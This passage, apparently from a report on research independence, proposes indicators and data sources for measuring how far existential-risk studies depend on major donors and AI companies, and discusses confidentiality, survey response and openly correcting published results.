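| Funding | Total income, and its concentration by original donor and by whoever chose the grants | The size, dates, original donor and selecting body of every grant |
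| Jobs | Number of permanent posts, and their share of all researchers and of university researchers | Each job's employer and end date, and who pays if a grant ends |
| Training | How many newcomers still work in the field after three years, and for whom | Newcomers' later employers, and those employers' main funders |
| Review | Share of papers judged by people who don't depend on the field's main donors | Places of publication, who appoints and pays their editors, and reviewers' main funders |
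| AI companies | Share of outside tests with more than basic access, and share of announced studies published | Terms and length of access, and a register of studies |
| Leadership | Share of new directors and editors with earlier ties to a main donor | Career histories and a survey of outside academics |
| Lost funding | Share of lost income that other funders replaced within a year | Grants that ended early or that a funder did not renew |

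The assessment should give the counts behind every percentage, since a share can rise just because the field has shrunk. For existential-risk studies, the part of the assessment about AI companies would be short.

Many of these records are confidential. Institutes might give them to a university team that promised to publish only totals, though in a small field readers could sometimes work out whom the totals described. The team would also need funding, preferably from a source outside the field, since its results could embarrass a donor.

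An anonymous survey could also ask researchers whether they had held back a finding because of a funder. Even in the central bank survey, which asked independent academics about someone else's appointment, only 44.6 per cent of those contacted replied. Researchers with a grant at stake may be less willing to answer, especially those who are most worried.

The team will also make mistakes, so it needs a way to correct them openly. The European University Association, which scores university autonomy across European countries, changed its results for Lithuania, Portugal, Spain and Türkiye after publishing a comparison in March 2023, and issued a document listing the affected tables, graphs and maps. A yearly profile should list its corrections in the same way, and recalculate earlier years whenever a definition changes. Otherwise a new definition of a permanent post could look like a sudden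 gain in job security.
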